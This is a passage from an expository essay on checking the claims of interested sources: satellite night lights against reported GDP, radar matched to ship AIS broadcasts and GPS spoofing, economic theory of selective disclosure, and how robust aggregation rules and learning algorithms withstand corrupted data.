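The country constant absorbs lasting differences, such as a habit of lighting motorways, and the year constant absorbs anything that affects all countries at once, such as a new satellite. If everyone reports honestly, γ should be zero; otherwise, γ/β estimates the exaggeration *s*. Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and graded their governments with the *Freedom in the World* index from Freedom House, a US research and advocacy organisation. The elasticity was higher in autocracies, and the main estimates imply that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy growing by 2% a year would report 2.7%, and after 21 years it would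 have reported total growth of 75% instead of 52%. The method would miss a government that overstated its GDP by the same proportion every year, because the country constant would absorb that too.

*b* may also differ between countries for reasons other than exaggeration. A factory town and a farming district, for example, can earn the same income but give off very different amounts of light at night. Martinez found that the gap between regimes remained after allowing for many country characteristics, including economic structure and level of development. The gap was also wider where governments had more to gain from exaggerating or faced weaker constraints. This second result is harder to attribute to innocent differences between countries, because the amount of light a farm gives off has no obvious connection with a government's incentive to exaggerate.

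Still, the relation between lights and income varies. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci, 2026) compared lights with local GDP or income in five countries. At the finest scale, the elasticity was close to one in Italy and the United States, roughly one in Brazil, and well below one in Indonesia and Kenya. If the same pattern holds between countries, poverty lowers the elasticity. Autocracies tend to be poorer, so this would make their exaggeration look smaller than it is. But the paper compared places within countries, while Martinez's regression follows countries over time, so the result is only suggestive.

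Their mathematics implies that noise in the lights data could also create a false difference. Lights depend on more than income, and this noise lowers the estimated slope when one uses lights to predict income. In the simplest case, the estimate is μ(1 − κ), where μ is the true elasticity and κ is the share of the variation in lights that is noise. If κ were 30% in democracies and 5% in autocracies, the estimated elasticity would be about 36% higher in autocracies even if no government lied. That would be a large difference in noise, and probably in the wrong direction, because lights are a poorer guide to income where much of the territory is dark. Combining small places into larger areas also pulls the elasticity towards one. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) likewise found that elasticities in China, the United States and Indonesia vary with spatial scale,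 period and whether a place is metropolitan.

Satellite light data also contain errors. Martinez's data came from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), whose sensor reaches its maximum reading in bright city centres and can't record further increases there. It also blurs light into neighbouring areas. Regan and co-authors (2025) corrected a 1992–2023 series for both faults and for changes of satellite, and the corrected series predicted local development in low-income settings better than the original. In Gibson, Jiang and Zhang's *Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?*, the estimated economic harm from typhoons in Philippine municipalities was over 50% larger with DMSP data than with data from its successor.

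For national averages the smearing is probably a minor problem, because most of the stray light stays inside the country. The maximum reading is a bigger concern. Once a city centre has reached it, GDP can grow with no change in recorded light, which raises the elasticity. This should happen mainly in rich countries, many of them democracies, but it could also make honestly reported figures from a rich autocracy look inflated. Running Martinez's regression on corrected data would show how much of the 35% remains.

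Even if the whole 35% reflects exaggeration, it is an average and does not show that any particular country exaggerates. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) used night lights to weight various indicators of the Chinese economy. The resulting estimates contradicted the idea that the economy shrank sharply in late 2015, and were consistent with growth above the official rate. The main assumption is that errors in the lights data are independent of errors in the other indicators, according to a post about the work on Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The method allows the relation between lights and true growth to change over time or between regions. The second measurement therefore does not have to be very accurate, as long as its errors have different causes from those in the first.

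Treating every gap as manipulation is also risky. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024) predicts the "true" GDP of 195 countries from their night-time lights and uses political variables to explain the gaps between those predictions and official figures, with separate results for countries that over-report and under-report. But with any such prediction, some countries' official figures will be above the predicted values and others below, even if every country reports honestly.

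### Matching ships to their broadcasts

The comparison can be much more direct for ships, because a radar image shows individual vessels and each AIS broadcast gives a position. The earlier finding that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels are missing from public tracking comes from Paolo and colleagues' analysis of satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 and 53 billion AIS positions.

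Their software first looked for pixels much brighter than the surrounding water. A neural network then checked whether each bright spot was a real object and estimated its length. The next step was to find the broadcast that belonged to it. As in the study by Kroodsma and colleagues, few broadcasts came at the exact moment of the image, and several ships might be nearby. For each possible pair, Paolo and colleagues calculated:

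score = *p* × *L*<sub>detect</sub> × *L*<sub>match</sub>

Here *p* is the probability that the broadcasting ship was at the detected position when the satellite passed, based on a year of data on how ships of each type and speed move in the minutes before and after a broadcast. *L*<sub>detect</sub> is the chance that the radar would have picked up a ship of that size there. *L*<sub>match</sub> measures how well the ship's length on record fits the length in the image, so a small boat rarely matches a large detection. The software accepted the best pair, removed it and repeated the process.

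The matching also needed a minimum score. Paolo and colleagues calculated from the radar's detection rates that about 17 million appearances of broadcasting ships should have shown up in the images, and they chose the minimum score that produced that many matches. This makes the total about right, but individual matches can still be wrong, so the result is better evidence about a fleet or a region than about a named ship.

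| Task | Performance |
|---|---|
| Detecting ships longer than 50 m | More than 95% found |
| Detecting ships of 25–50 m | About 80% found |
| Detecting ships of 15–20 m | About 60% found |
| False detections | Probably below 2% of all detections |
| Telling a ship or structure from noise | 97.5% correct |
| Telling fishing vessels from others | 90.5% correct |

The missed ships are mostly small, and small boats are less likely to carry AIS, so the true share of untracked vessels is probably higher than the estimate. How many of the untracked vessels were fishing is also uncertain, because the result depends on an assumption about the whole fleet. The radar showed about 30,000 untracked vessels at any moment. The model classed 77% of them as fishing vessels if the researchers assumed that two-thirds of all vessels were fishing, and 63% if they assumed one-third.

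The second measurement also depended partly on the first. The classifier learned to recognize fishing vessels from ships that broadcast their identity, and was then applied to ships that did not. It used each vessel's length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port. Paolo and colleagues expect it to mistake some fishing vessels for other ships in places like Southeast Asia, where few vessels broadcast. Some AIS records also gave the wrong length, and a few of these errors entered the training data.

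Despite these problems, the radar results differed from the AIS results by far more than classification errors could explain. AIS alone suggested that Europe and Asia had similar amounts of industrial fishing, but Asia had 70% of the fishing vessels detected by radar. In the Mediterranean, AIS showed more than ten times as many fishing hours for European countries as for African ones, while radar showed vessels split fairly evenly between north and south. Collecting more AIS data from the ships that already broadcast would not have corrected either comparison.

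### Silent ships and false positions

Detecting a ship that has turned off its transmitter requires different methods from detecting one that transmits a false position. A silent ship can leave a radar detection with no matching broadcast, while a false position leaves a broadcast with no ship at that location and perhaps an unexplained detection somewhere else.

The main difficulty with silent ships is still that many gaps in tracking have innocent causes. Most of the untracked cargo and energy vessels in Asia, for example, were in areas of poor satellite reception, and some governments restrict data from receivers on shore. The share of silent vessels also varies by region. In the high-seas images that Kroodsma and colleagues studied, such vessels did about 35% of the longline fishing north of Madagascar but 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. Sharma's 2026 system, *DarkVesselNet*,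 is designed to identify individual ships that are hiding.

The timing of fishing activity can also help distinguish evasion from poor reception. Paolo and colleagues found the world's densest fishing activity in 2017–2019 west of the Korean Peninsula, nearly all of it previously unmapped. It peaked every May, when China bans fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. Poor reception wouldn't vary with fishing bans or border closures, so this timing is better evidence of evasion than the missing broadcasts alone, though it doesn't show who sent the boats or what permission they had.

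False positions often come from someone other than the ship's crew. In GPS spoofing, a transmitter sends imitation satellite-navigation signals stronger than the real ones. The ship's receiver calculates a wrong position and the ship's AIS equipment broadcasts it, so an honest crew sends a false report. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, distinguish this from "self-spoofing", where the ship's GPS works correctly but someone falsifies the AIS message.

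The researchers searched the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. A standard motion model predicted each ship's next position, assuming constant speed and direction. The software flagged positions more than 5 km from the prediction, speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. One odd position means little, since 36% of the vessels had at least one deviation of more than 5 km in the raw data. The software therefore recorded an episode only if at least 70% of the positions over half an hour were abnormal, and then looked for areas where many ships had such episodes.

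This produced 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and remained stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same interference there that January. They also found persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war.

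*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on data from mid-December 2025 onwards. It flagged an event when the reported positions of at least two ships jumped from the same area (typically with a radius of 10 km) to almost the same point (typically within 10 metres). The test found repeated events near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg and Murmansk, in the Black Sea and at the Israeli port of Haifa, where ships often appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. But it also raised daily alarms around Amsterdam that probably came from faulty data. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) also warns that abnormal AIS data do not necessarily mean that anyone interfered with satellite navigation.

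Both spoofing detectors look for events that affect several ships, so they leave out the most important case for this topic, a single ship that falsifies its position. A strange track from one ship may also come from a broken transmitter or an identification number that two ships share. A careful operator could also broadcast a false route that passes every check on speed and direction. Detecting such a route takes an outside observation, like the radar image that showed empty water at the position the tanker Skipper was broadcasting. The satellites that Paolo and colleagues used covered most coastal waters only about once every six days, so many false tracks have no image to compare them with.

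### When the second measurement can be deceived

Winkel and colleagues suggest that some false GPS tracks may have been designed to resemble ordinary ship movements. Near Kaliningrad and in the Black Sea, they found several ships apparently travelling around the same smooth circles. Ships near Haifa also made circles, but these were irregular and usually belonged to one ship each, so they were probably real manoeuvres or fishing. The imitations so far are poor enough to detect, but better ones are possible.

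Interference can also make a ship that is reporting a false position seem not to be reporting at all. Near St Petersburg, Winkel and colleagues found an area of roughly 25 by 50 km with no reported positions over three days. They could not tell whether spoofing had moved the ships' reported positions elsewhere or the receivers had failed to pick up their signals.

Image analysis has similar weaknesses. A modern decoy may only have to fool a classifier, whereas the dummy landing craft of 1944 had to fool a person looking at a photograph. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. A human analyst probably still would. The tyres may have had other purposes, such as protection against drones.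 How often such measures work is hard to know because both sides have reason to keep the results secret.

A vessel may also escape notice without any disguise, because the software has to ignore some things to avoid false alarms. Paolo and colleagues excluded everything within 1 km of the shore and removed objects that stayed in one place over many images, which also removed ships at anchor for long periods. Detection was worse when ships were less than 1 km apart. The exclusions are sensible for mapping honest traffic, but a contributor who knows the method's limits can exploit them.

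National lights are harder to fake. To support a false growth rate, a government would have to make the country brighter year after year and pay for the electricity. The governments in Martinez's data had little reason to try, since few people used lights to check GDP for most of that period. That could change if lenders began to rely on lights. The 35% estimate is based on governments that had probably not adapted to the check, so it may not predict how well the check would work on governments that had.

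### From a discrepancy to an accusation

How strongly an empty radar image suggests that a ship misreported its position depends on how often radar misses ships. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a ship is not where it claims to be, and then a radar image taken at the moment of its broadcast shows nothing there. Radar misses at most about 5% of ships longer than 50 metres, so an empty image is at least about 20 times more probable if the ship is elsewhere. The odds that it is elsewhere rise from 1:9 to at least 20:9, a probability of about 69%. For a ship of 25 to 50 metres, which radar misses about 20% of the time, the odds rise only to 5:9, or about 36%. A second empty image on another day would raise the probability for the larger ship to about 98%, unless something like a crowded anchorage made the radar miss it both times.

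None of this shows why the position was wrong. The captain may have lied, or someone on shore may have spoofed the receiver. Establishing a motive requires other evidence, such as a cargo under sanctions or a history of similar tracks.

When official GDP doesn't match satellite data on night lights, it can be unclear who is responsible. *Remote sensing the lie* (Prabakaran and Ashyrov, 2026) studied post-Communist countries from 1996 to 2020 and found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in control of corruption was associated with a 32% smaller gap between the two. The gap was largest outside the European Union, and EU members showed little sign of a systematic one. The paper does not claim that every discrepancy is deliberate. Corruption can also drive businesses off the books, which leaves statisticians with more to estimate. Manipulation can produce the same gap, whether officials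 falsify a known figure, guess conveniently where data are missing, choose a flattering method or interfere with the raw data. Local officials can also produce it by inflating their own numbers before the national statisticians receive them.

Many claims leave no physical trace that a satellite could measure. A radar image can show two tankers side by side, but not who owns the oil. Satellites couldn't have checked a bank's Libor submission or found an unpublished antidepressant trial. For most documents, the closest substitute for a satellite check is a provenance record, which can show where a claim came from without showing that it is true.

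## What theory says about parties who tell the truth selectively

A provenance record would not have exposed the antidepressant companies, because the published trials were real and came from the companies named on them. Doctors went wrong partly because they never saw the unpublished trials. Since about 1980, economists have studied sources like these, which cannot lie but can choose what to show. Their best-known result is that such a source cannot hide anything if certain demanding conditions hold. A system that simply averages what it receives does not meet one of those conditions.

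### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose an inspector gives every restaurant in a city a hygiene score from 1 to 5, and each score is equally common. A restaurant can display its certificate or hide it, but cannot forge one. Diners will pay more if they expect a higher score. At first, they assume that a restaurant with no certificate on display has the average score of 3.

| Score diners expect from a silent restaurant | Restaurants that gain by displaying |
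|---|---|
| 3 (average of all five scores) | 4 and 5 |
| 2 (average of 1, 2 and 3) | 3 |
| 1.5 (average of 1 and 2) | 2 |
| 1 | None |

The restaurant with a score of 1 gains nothing by displaying its certificate, but diners now know its score anyway. Economists call this process unravelling.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". A vague truth therefore earns the seller no more than stating the exact number. The buyer can work this out without any past experience with the seller, just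 by understanding what the seller wants.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a more general version for a salesman with several pieces of data. The salesman can always report everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with a belief at least as favourable as the full truth would. But if buyers draw correct conclusions on average, their average belief can't be more favourable than the average truth. Both conditions can hold only if every belief matches the truth. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", since the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad.

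This doesn't always work, as the antidepressant trials show. If it did, a law against lying would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

### Four conditions that often fail

The diners must know that the restaurant has a score to hide. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) traces the standard model without this condition to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). In that model, the source may have no evidence. Suppose the inspector has visited only half of the restaurants, chosen at random. Of every ten restaurants, five have no certificate and the other five have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the restaurants with scores of 1 and 2 hide their certificates, diners see seven silent restaurants. The five without certificates would average 3 if inspected, so the average for all seven is (15 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.6. A restaurant with a 3 gains by displaying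 its certificate, but one with a 2 is better off silent, so the process stops at 3.

Diners can't tell the two silent bad restaurants from the five that have nothing to show, so the two look better than they are and the five look worse. If the inspector had visited 90% of restaurants, only those with a score of 1 would hide it, and diners would expect about 1.7 from a silent restaurant. Silence is therefore weaker evidence against a source when honest sources are often silent. In ship tracking, many gaps have innocent causes, so silence is often weak evidence.

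The reader must also know which conclusion the source wants. Suppose a consultant has measured something on the same scale of 1 to 5, and the reader can't tell whether the consultant's client wants a high figure or a low one. If both kinds of client are equally common, consultants whose clients want a high figure hide a 1 or a 2, and those whose clients want a low figure hide a 4 or a 5. The hidden figures average 3, so a reader who is given no figure keeps an estimate of 3, and the unwelcome figures stay hidden. *Strategic Argumentation* also models an expert whose preference the decision maker doesn't know, and explores whether this can explain why biased experts sometimes volunteer facts that hurt their case. Uncertainty about what a source wants is probably common on the web, where a page often doesn't show who paid for it.

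The argument requires disclosure to cost almost nothing. Grossman notes that a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. If displaying a certificate cost a restaurant the equivalent of 1.2 points, the process in the table would stop early. The restaurants with scores of 5 and 4 would still display theirs, and diners would expect a 2 from the rest. A restaurant with a 3 would get only 1.8 by displaying its certificate, so it would stay silent. Where proof is too expensive, Grossman suggests a warranty instead. For example, a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't have to explain every past case.

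Finally, the reader has to be sceptical. If half of the diners still assume that a silent restaurant deserves a 3, and the other half correctly expect a 1.5, the average expectation is 2.25, and a restaurant with a 2 does better by hiding its score. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, similarly find that a monopolist whose product may have harmful effects is less likely to disclose when more consumers are unaware of those possible effects. Careless readers therefore also reduce the evidence available to careful ones.

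### Picking the best of many items

A source with a lot of evidence may not need to be silent. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst of those.

The value of the reported items then depends on how many the source had to choose from. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory game around this idea in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. It contains balls marked A, B, C or D, and As make up 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% in a yellow one. A sender sees the colour of the urn, draws some balls, putting each one back, and shows a few to a receiver, who has to judge how likely the urn is to be red. The sender wants the receiver to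 think it is red. Suppose the receiver sees three As.

| Balls the sender drew | Chance of at least three As, red urn | Chance, yellow urn | Likelihood ratio of three As | Probability that the urn is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 91 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 7% | 13 | 93% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

All three balls are genuine in every row. But with 50 draws, a sender with a yellow urn can nearly always find three As, so showing them proves almost nothing.

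A moderate amount of selection can help the receiver. Farina and colleagues measure how informative the exchange is by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer. When the sender can show three balls, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.70 if the sender drew three, 0.85 if the sender drew ten, and 0.24 if the sender drew 50. With ten draws, a red urn yields at least three As nine times out of ten, so a sender who can't show three As has almost certainly drawn from a yellow urn. When the sender can show only one ball, the predicted correlation falls from 0.48 with one draw to 0.45 with ten and 0.05 with 50.

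The receiver can make these corrections only if it knows how many balls the sender drew. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) considers a reader who can't verify whether the source left data out or how much it had. The source's best strategy is roughly to claim a better result than the true one and show a dataset that would look typical if the claim were true. For example, a shop with 600 good ratings and 400 bad ones might make readers suspicious if it published only the good ones. If it deletes 250 of the bad ones, it can show 750 ratings, 80% of them good, which looks like the record of a better but ordinary shop. A reader who knew there had been 1,000 ratings could ask about the missing 250. The paper also concludes that extra data help the source persuade whether or not they are informative, so a source may collect too much when data are cheap.

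### When competition can replace scepticism

Courts and newspapers rely instead on an opposing party to reveal what the first party hides. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated reader who is well informed about the subject and the parties' interests may not need competition between parties at all. If the reader is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough. The main exception is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the reader then needs less knowledge and scepticism. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this condition as requiring that at least one party want the truth known, whatever it is.

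Suppose each restaurant has a rival that knows its score, can prove it and wants diners to expect a low one. Even if diners naively assume that silence means a 3, the restaurant reveals a 4 or a 5 and the rival reveals a 1 or a 2, so diners always infer the right score without having to think about anyone's motives. But a second party that wants the same conclusion as the first adds nothing. During the financial crisis, all the Libor banks wanted to look healthy, so none had a reason to expose another's low submission. Two drug companies might each be glad to publicise the other's failed trials, but neither would want to publish evidence that their whole class of drugs is weak.

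The opponent also needs access to the evidence. A rival drug company could not have published trials it had never seen. This is probably the condition that fails most often in practice, because the party with the most to hide usually holds the records.

Competition also works less well once the parties can misreport. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two fully informed senders who want opposite decisions and can lie, with a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. The reader would learn the truth if lying were impossible and nothing if it carried no penalty. With the penalty, there are equilibria in which the reader always decides correctly, but they depend on odd beliefs, such as that a sender who departs from the expected report has deliberately harmed its own case. Under more sensible beliefs, each sender sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the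 reader is sometimes misled. A reader who sees two conflicting reports knows only that at least one sender is misreporting.

Letting each side attack the other's evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models two opposed parties who gather evidence and choose what to show a court. In this model, letting a party test whether its opponent has withheld something makes the court's decisions worse unless there are suitable safeguards.

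### A reader who averages what each side shows

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider a reader with no scepticism. Two camps, one wanting a high answer and the other a low one, each own a set of true findings about the same quantity. A platform decides how much weight each camp can have, each camp decides which of its findings to release, and the reader averages what appears.

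In the main example, a finding is 9 with probability 1/5 and 4 with probability 4/5, so the true mean is 5. A camp with 100 findings would have about 20 nines and 80 fours. Suppose the platform gives each camp half of the total weight and lets it put all of that weight on the findings it chooses to show. The high camp shows only nines and the low camp shows only fours, so the average is 6.5. This average doesn't depend on how common nines are. If they made up three-fifths of the findings, the true mean would be 7, but the reader would still get 6.5.

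The platform could instead assign each finding a fixed weight in advance, in this case 1/200 of the total, and discard that weight if the owner withholds the finding. The high camp still shows its 20 nines and the low camp its 80 fours, but the nines now have only 20 units of weight and the fours have 80, so the average is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5. This is the right answer, even though both camps have hidden most of the findings that hurt them and the reader has made no correction for that.

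Each camp's choice depends on the other's. Adding a finding raises the average only if the finding is above the current average, so the high camp wants to show everything above that point and the low camp everything below it. The average settles at the value *c* where the two pulls are equal:

½ × ⅕ × (9 − *c*) = ½ × ⅘ × (*c* − 4)

The left side multiplies the high camp's half of the weight by the fraction of its findings that are nines and by how far a nine lies above *c*. The right side is the same calculation for the low camp's fours. Multiplying both sides by 10 gives 9 − *c* = 4(*c* − 4), so *c* = 5, which is the true mean. Deviations above and below a mean always balance, so equal weights give the true mean whenever both camps draw from the same kind of evidence and have plenty of it. Cao and Sun also prove that any finite set of findings leads to a single result when each camp knows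 what the other holds, so the platform doesn't have to guess which of several outcomes will occur.

Readers can tell that nines are rare because they see 20 findings from one side and 80 from the other. An editor who wanted to be fair might be uneasy about that imbalance, but evening up the numbers would bring back the 6.5.

The result holds only if the list of findings is fixed before anyone knows the outcomes, and a camp cannot add entries, post one twice or replace a disappointing study with a new one. If the high camp could register each nine four times, it would have 160 entries, half of them nines, and the answer would rise to about 5.9 even though the camp's total weight was still capped at half. There must also be two opposed sides. Without the low camp, the reader would see only nines and conclude 9.

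Equal weights can also be wrong when the two camps hold different kinds of evidence. In another of Cao and Sun's examples, the true value is 4 or 6. The high camp's findings are more widely scattered when it is 4, and the low camp's are when it is 6. Equal weights give estimates of 4.3 and 5.7. If the platform thinks 6 is 80% likely, its best fixed division gives the high camp about 61% of the weight. That changes the estimates to 4.48 and 5.87 and cuts the expected squared error by about a third, but no fixed division gets both cases right. Even when the estimate is correct on average, selection by both camps makes it less precise. For findings spread evenly over a range, its variance is 25% higher than under full disclosure.

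The rule about expiring weight matters most. With full concentration, and a range of possible findings that doesn't change with the truth, the result depends only on the two ends of that range and on how the platform divides the weight, so the reader learns nothing from the evidence. Cao and Sun show that even a little reallocation makes both camps more selective, though they don't claim that the harm grows steadily with the amount reallocated.

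### How people respond to silence and selection

Experiments suggest that human readers fall between Milgrom's sceptic and Cao and Sun's averager. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game in which a sender with private information could reveal it or stay silent. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

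Farina and colleagues ran their urn game with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each student played 30 rounds as either sender or receiver, with a new partner each round. The analysis uses the last 15 rounds. Senders could show at most one ball or at most three. They drew either exactly as many balls as they could show, or 10, or 50. Senders earned more when receivers thought a red urn was more likely, and receivers earned more on average for accurate answers. The table gives the share of permitted balls that senders showed.

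| Balls the sender could show | No extra balls drawn | 10 drawn | 50 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 63% | 95% | 97% |

When senders had no extra balls to choose from, they showed about two thirds of what they could have. The theory predicts at least 78% disclosure with one ball and at least 73% with three, so unravelling was incomplete. When senders had many balls to choose from, they picked the best ones and showed almost as many as they could, so a rule forcing them to show three would have changed very little.

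Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more balls to choose from, but not sceptical enough, and they were too optimistic in all six versions of the game. Their errors were about as large for selected evidence as for concealed evidence, and larger than for evidence that the sender had neither selected nor concealed. Because selection was much more common than concealment, it did more damage overall. The outcome would have been worse without a minority of senders who declined to show their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they disliked misleading people.

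These receivers also had information that most readers, including people reading product reviews, don't get. They knew how many balls the sender had drawn, and after every round they found out the urn's colour and which balls the sender had left out.

Receivers also seem to miss less obvious clues. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders with two attributes to disclose revealed more unfavourable information than senders with one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a sender who revealed one attribute and hid the other. The receivers did not become more suspicious.

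### Systems that average or count what they receive

A fusion model that averages its inputs and ignores what is missing does not take the first step in the unravelling argument. If only the restaurants with scores of 3, 4 and 5 display their certificates, the model will estimate the city's average as 4 instead of 3. The displayed certificates would not reveal the error, and it would not shrink if the city had ten times as many restaurants.

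A model that counts favourable items, or multiplies their likelihood ratios, can make a larger error. An A is 4.5 times as likely to come from a red urn as from a yellow one, so three As multiply the odds by 4.5³, or 91. That is correct if the sender drew three balls. If the sender drew 50, the correct multiplier is 1.1, and the model will give red a probability of 99% instead of 53%. The number of favourable items that reach such a model partly reflects how much material the source had to choose from, and a large company or a government may have a great deal.

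Cao and Sun's example also shows a problem with the common advice to count each source once. That rule protects against a source that repeats itself, but a system that averages each source's items before averaging the sources lets a source shift weight from the items it withholds to the items it shows. In the example, the high camp's average is 9, the low camp's is 4, and the system reports 6.5. Counting every displayed item equally would have given 5, but only because neither camp could add copies. To guard against both problems, a system has to cap each source's total weight and drop the weight of withheld items rather than reassign it, which requires knowing which items should exist.

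Some systems have such a list. The operator of a sensor network knows which sensors should report every hour, and a trial register lists studies before their results are in. A language model that answers from ten retrieved pages has no such list. If one side withholds a page, the next page in the ranking replaces it and may come from the same side. The web is therefore more like the version of the example that gives 6.5, except that there is often no organised opponent to pull the answer back.

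Where a list does exist, a missing report can have a likelihood ratio like any other. Suppose a factory runs its own emissions sensor, which loses 10% of its readings by accident. When emissions are over the limit, the operator also deletes half of the remaining readings. A reading then goes missing 55% of the time when emissions are over the limit and 10% of the time when they are not, a ratio of 5.5. If the chance of a violation was 10% beforehand, a missing reading raises it to about 38%. But if accidents destroy 40% of readings, the ratio is only 1.75 and the chance rises to about 16%. An operator who knows the regulator makes this calculation has a reason to keep an unreliable sensor.

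## How many corrupted sources a method can tolerate

An operator may do more or less damage by deleting readings than by forging them, and the amount depends partly on the rule that combines the readings. Statisticians describe a rule's resistance by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to push the result as far as they like. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) traces the idea to Hampel (1968) and Donoho and Huber (1983).

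An average of *n* reports has a breakdown point of 1/*n*, because a single absurd report can move it any distance. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives a formula by which a trimmed mean breaks when the corrupted reports outnumber those it discards at each end. Libor's calculation discarded four of 16 submissions at each end, so five banks could have broken it. A median breaks only when about half of the reports are corrupt. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that no equivariant rule (roughly, one whose result moves by 10 when every report moves by 10) can do better. If half of the reports are false, they can be a copy of the honest half shifted by any amount, and the numbers alone don't show which half is honest.

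When reports carry different weights, corrupted reports cannot move a weighted median arbitrarily far as long as they hold less than half of the total weight, as *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) explains. Curveball supplied about 97% of the human reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories, so a median taken over those reports would have matched his account.

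### Falsifying compared with withholding

Suppose seven sources measure the same quantity and get 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A contributor that wants a high figure owns the sources that got 1, 2 and 3. It can withhold those three measurements or replace each with 100.

| Rule | All seven reported honestly | 1, 2 and 3 withheld | 1, 2 and 3 replaced with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 5.5 | 46 |
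| Trimmed mean, dropping one at each end | 4 | 5.5 | 43.6 |
| Median | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |

Against falsification, the median is far better than the other two. Against withholding, the choice of rule makes no difference here.

Each low measurement the contributor withholds raises the median by half a place in the ranking, and each one it falsifies raises the median by a whole place. Withholding alone cannot raise the median above 7, the highest real measurement, and reaching 7 would require the contributor to own six of the seven sources. If it owned a fourth source and could falsify measurements, it could move the median to 100 or any other value.

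The breakdown point therefore doesn't account for many of the changes an interested contributor might want to make. With three of seven sources corrupted, the median has not broken down, but it has moved from 4 to 7, which would put it over a regulator's limit of 6.

### Why more data may not help

A system that learns from examples faces a similar problem, and collecting more examples does not solve it if the corrupted share stays the same. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an attacker who knows the truth and the learning algorithm, and who has a fixed probability β of being able to replace each example. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below β/(1 − β), even with unlimited examples and computing power. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy therefore requires keeping the corrupted share below about 9%.

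*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to change. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard definition of successful learning.) Against this attacker, the floor on the error rate is twice the corrupted share. Suppose a system learns which products are safe from 1,000 reports, 200 of them about one product, and the attacker can change 100 reports. Whether that product is safe or dangerous, the attacker can make 100 of its 200 reports say the opposite. The reports then split evenly in both cases, so the system has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it is wrong in 20% of cases, although the attacker changed only 10% of the data. More data in the same proportions would not help, because with 10,000 reports the split would be 1,000 to 1,000 and the system would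 still have to guess.

A system that may answer with probabilities does better. If it gives the disputed product a 50% chance of being safe, it is wrong in about half of such cases, whichever answer is true. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) derives the lowest error that such systems can guarantee. The table applies the formulas to a corrupted share of 10%.

| Attacker | Floor with definite answers | Floor with probabilities |
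|---|---|---|
| Corrupts examples at random | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Chooses which examples to corrupt | 20% | 15% |
| Same, but the system also has a trustworthy sample of cases without answers | 20% | 10% |

The extra sample helps because it shows how common each kind of case really is, which the attacker could otherwise distort. But the lowest achievable error is above zero in every case, even with the extra sample.

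### Keeping each source's data separate

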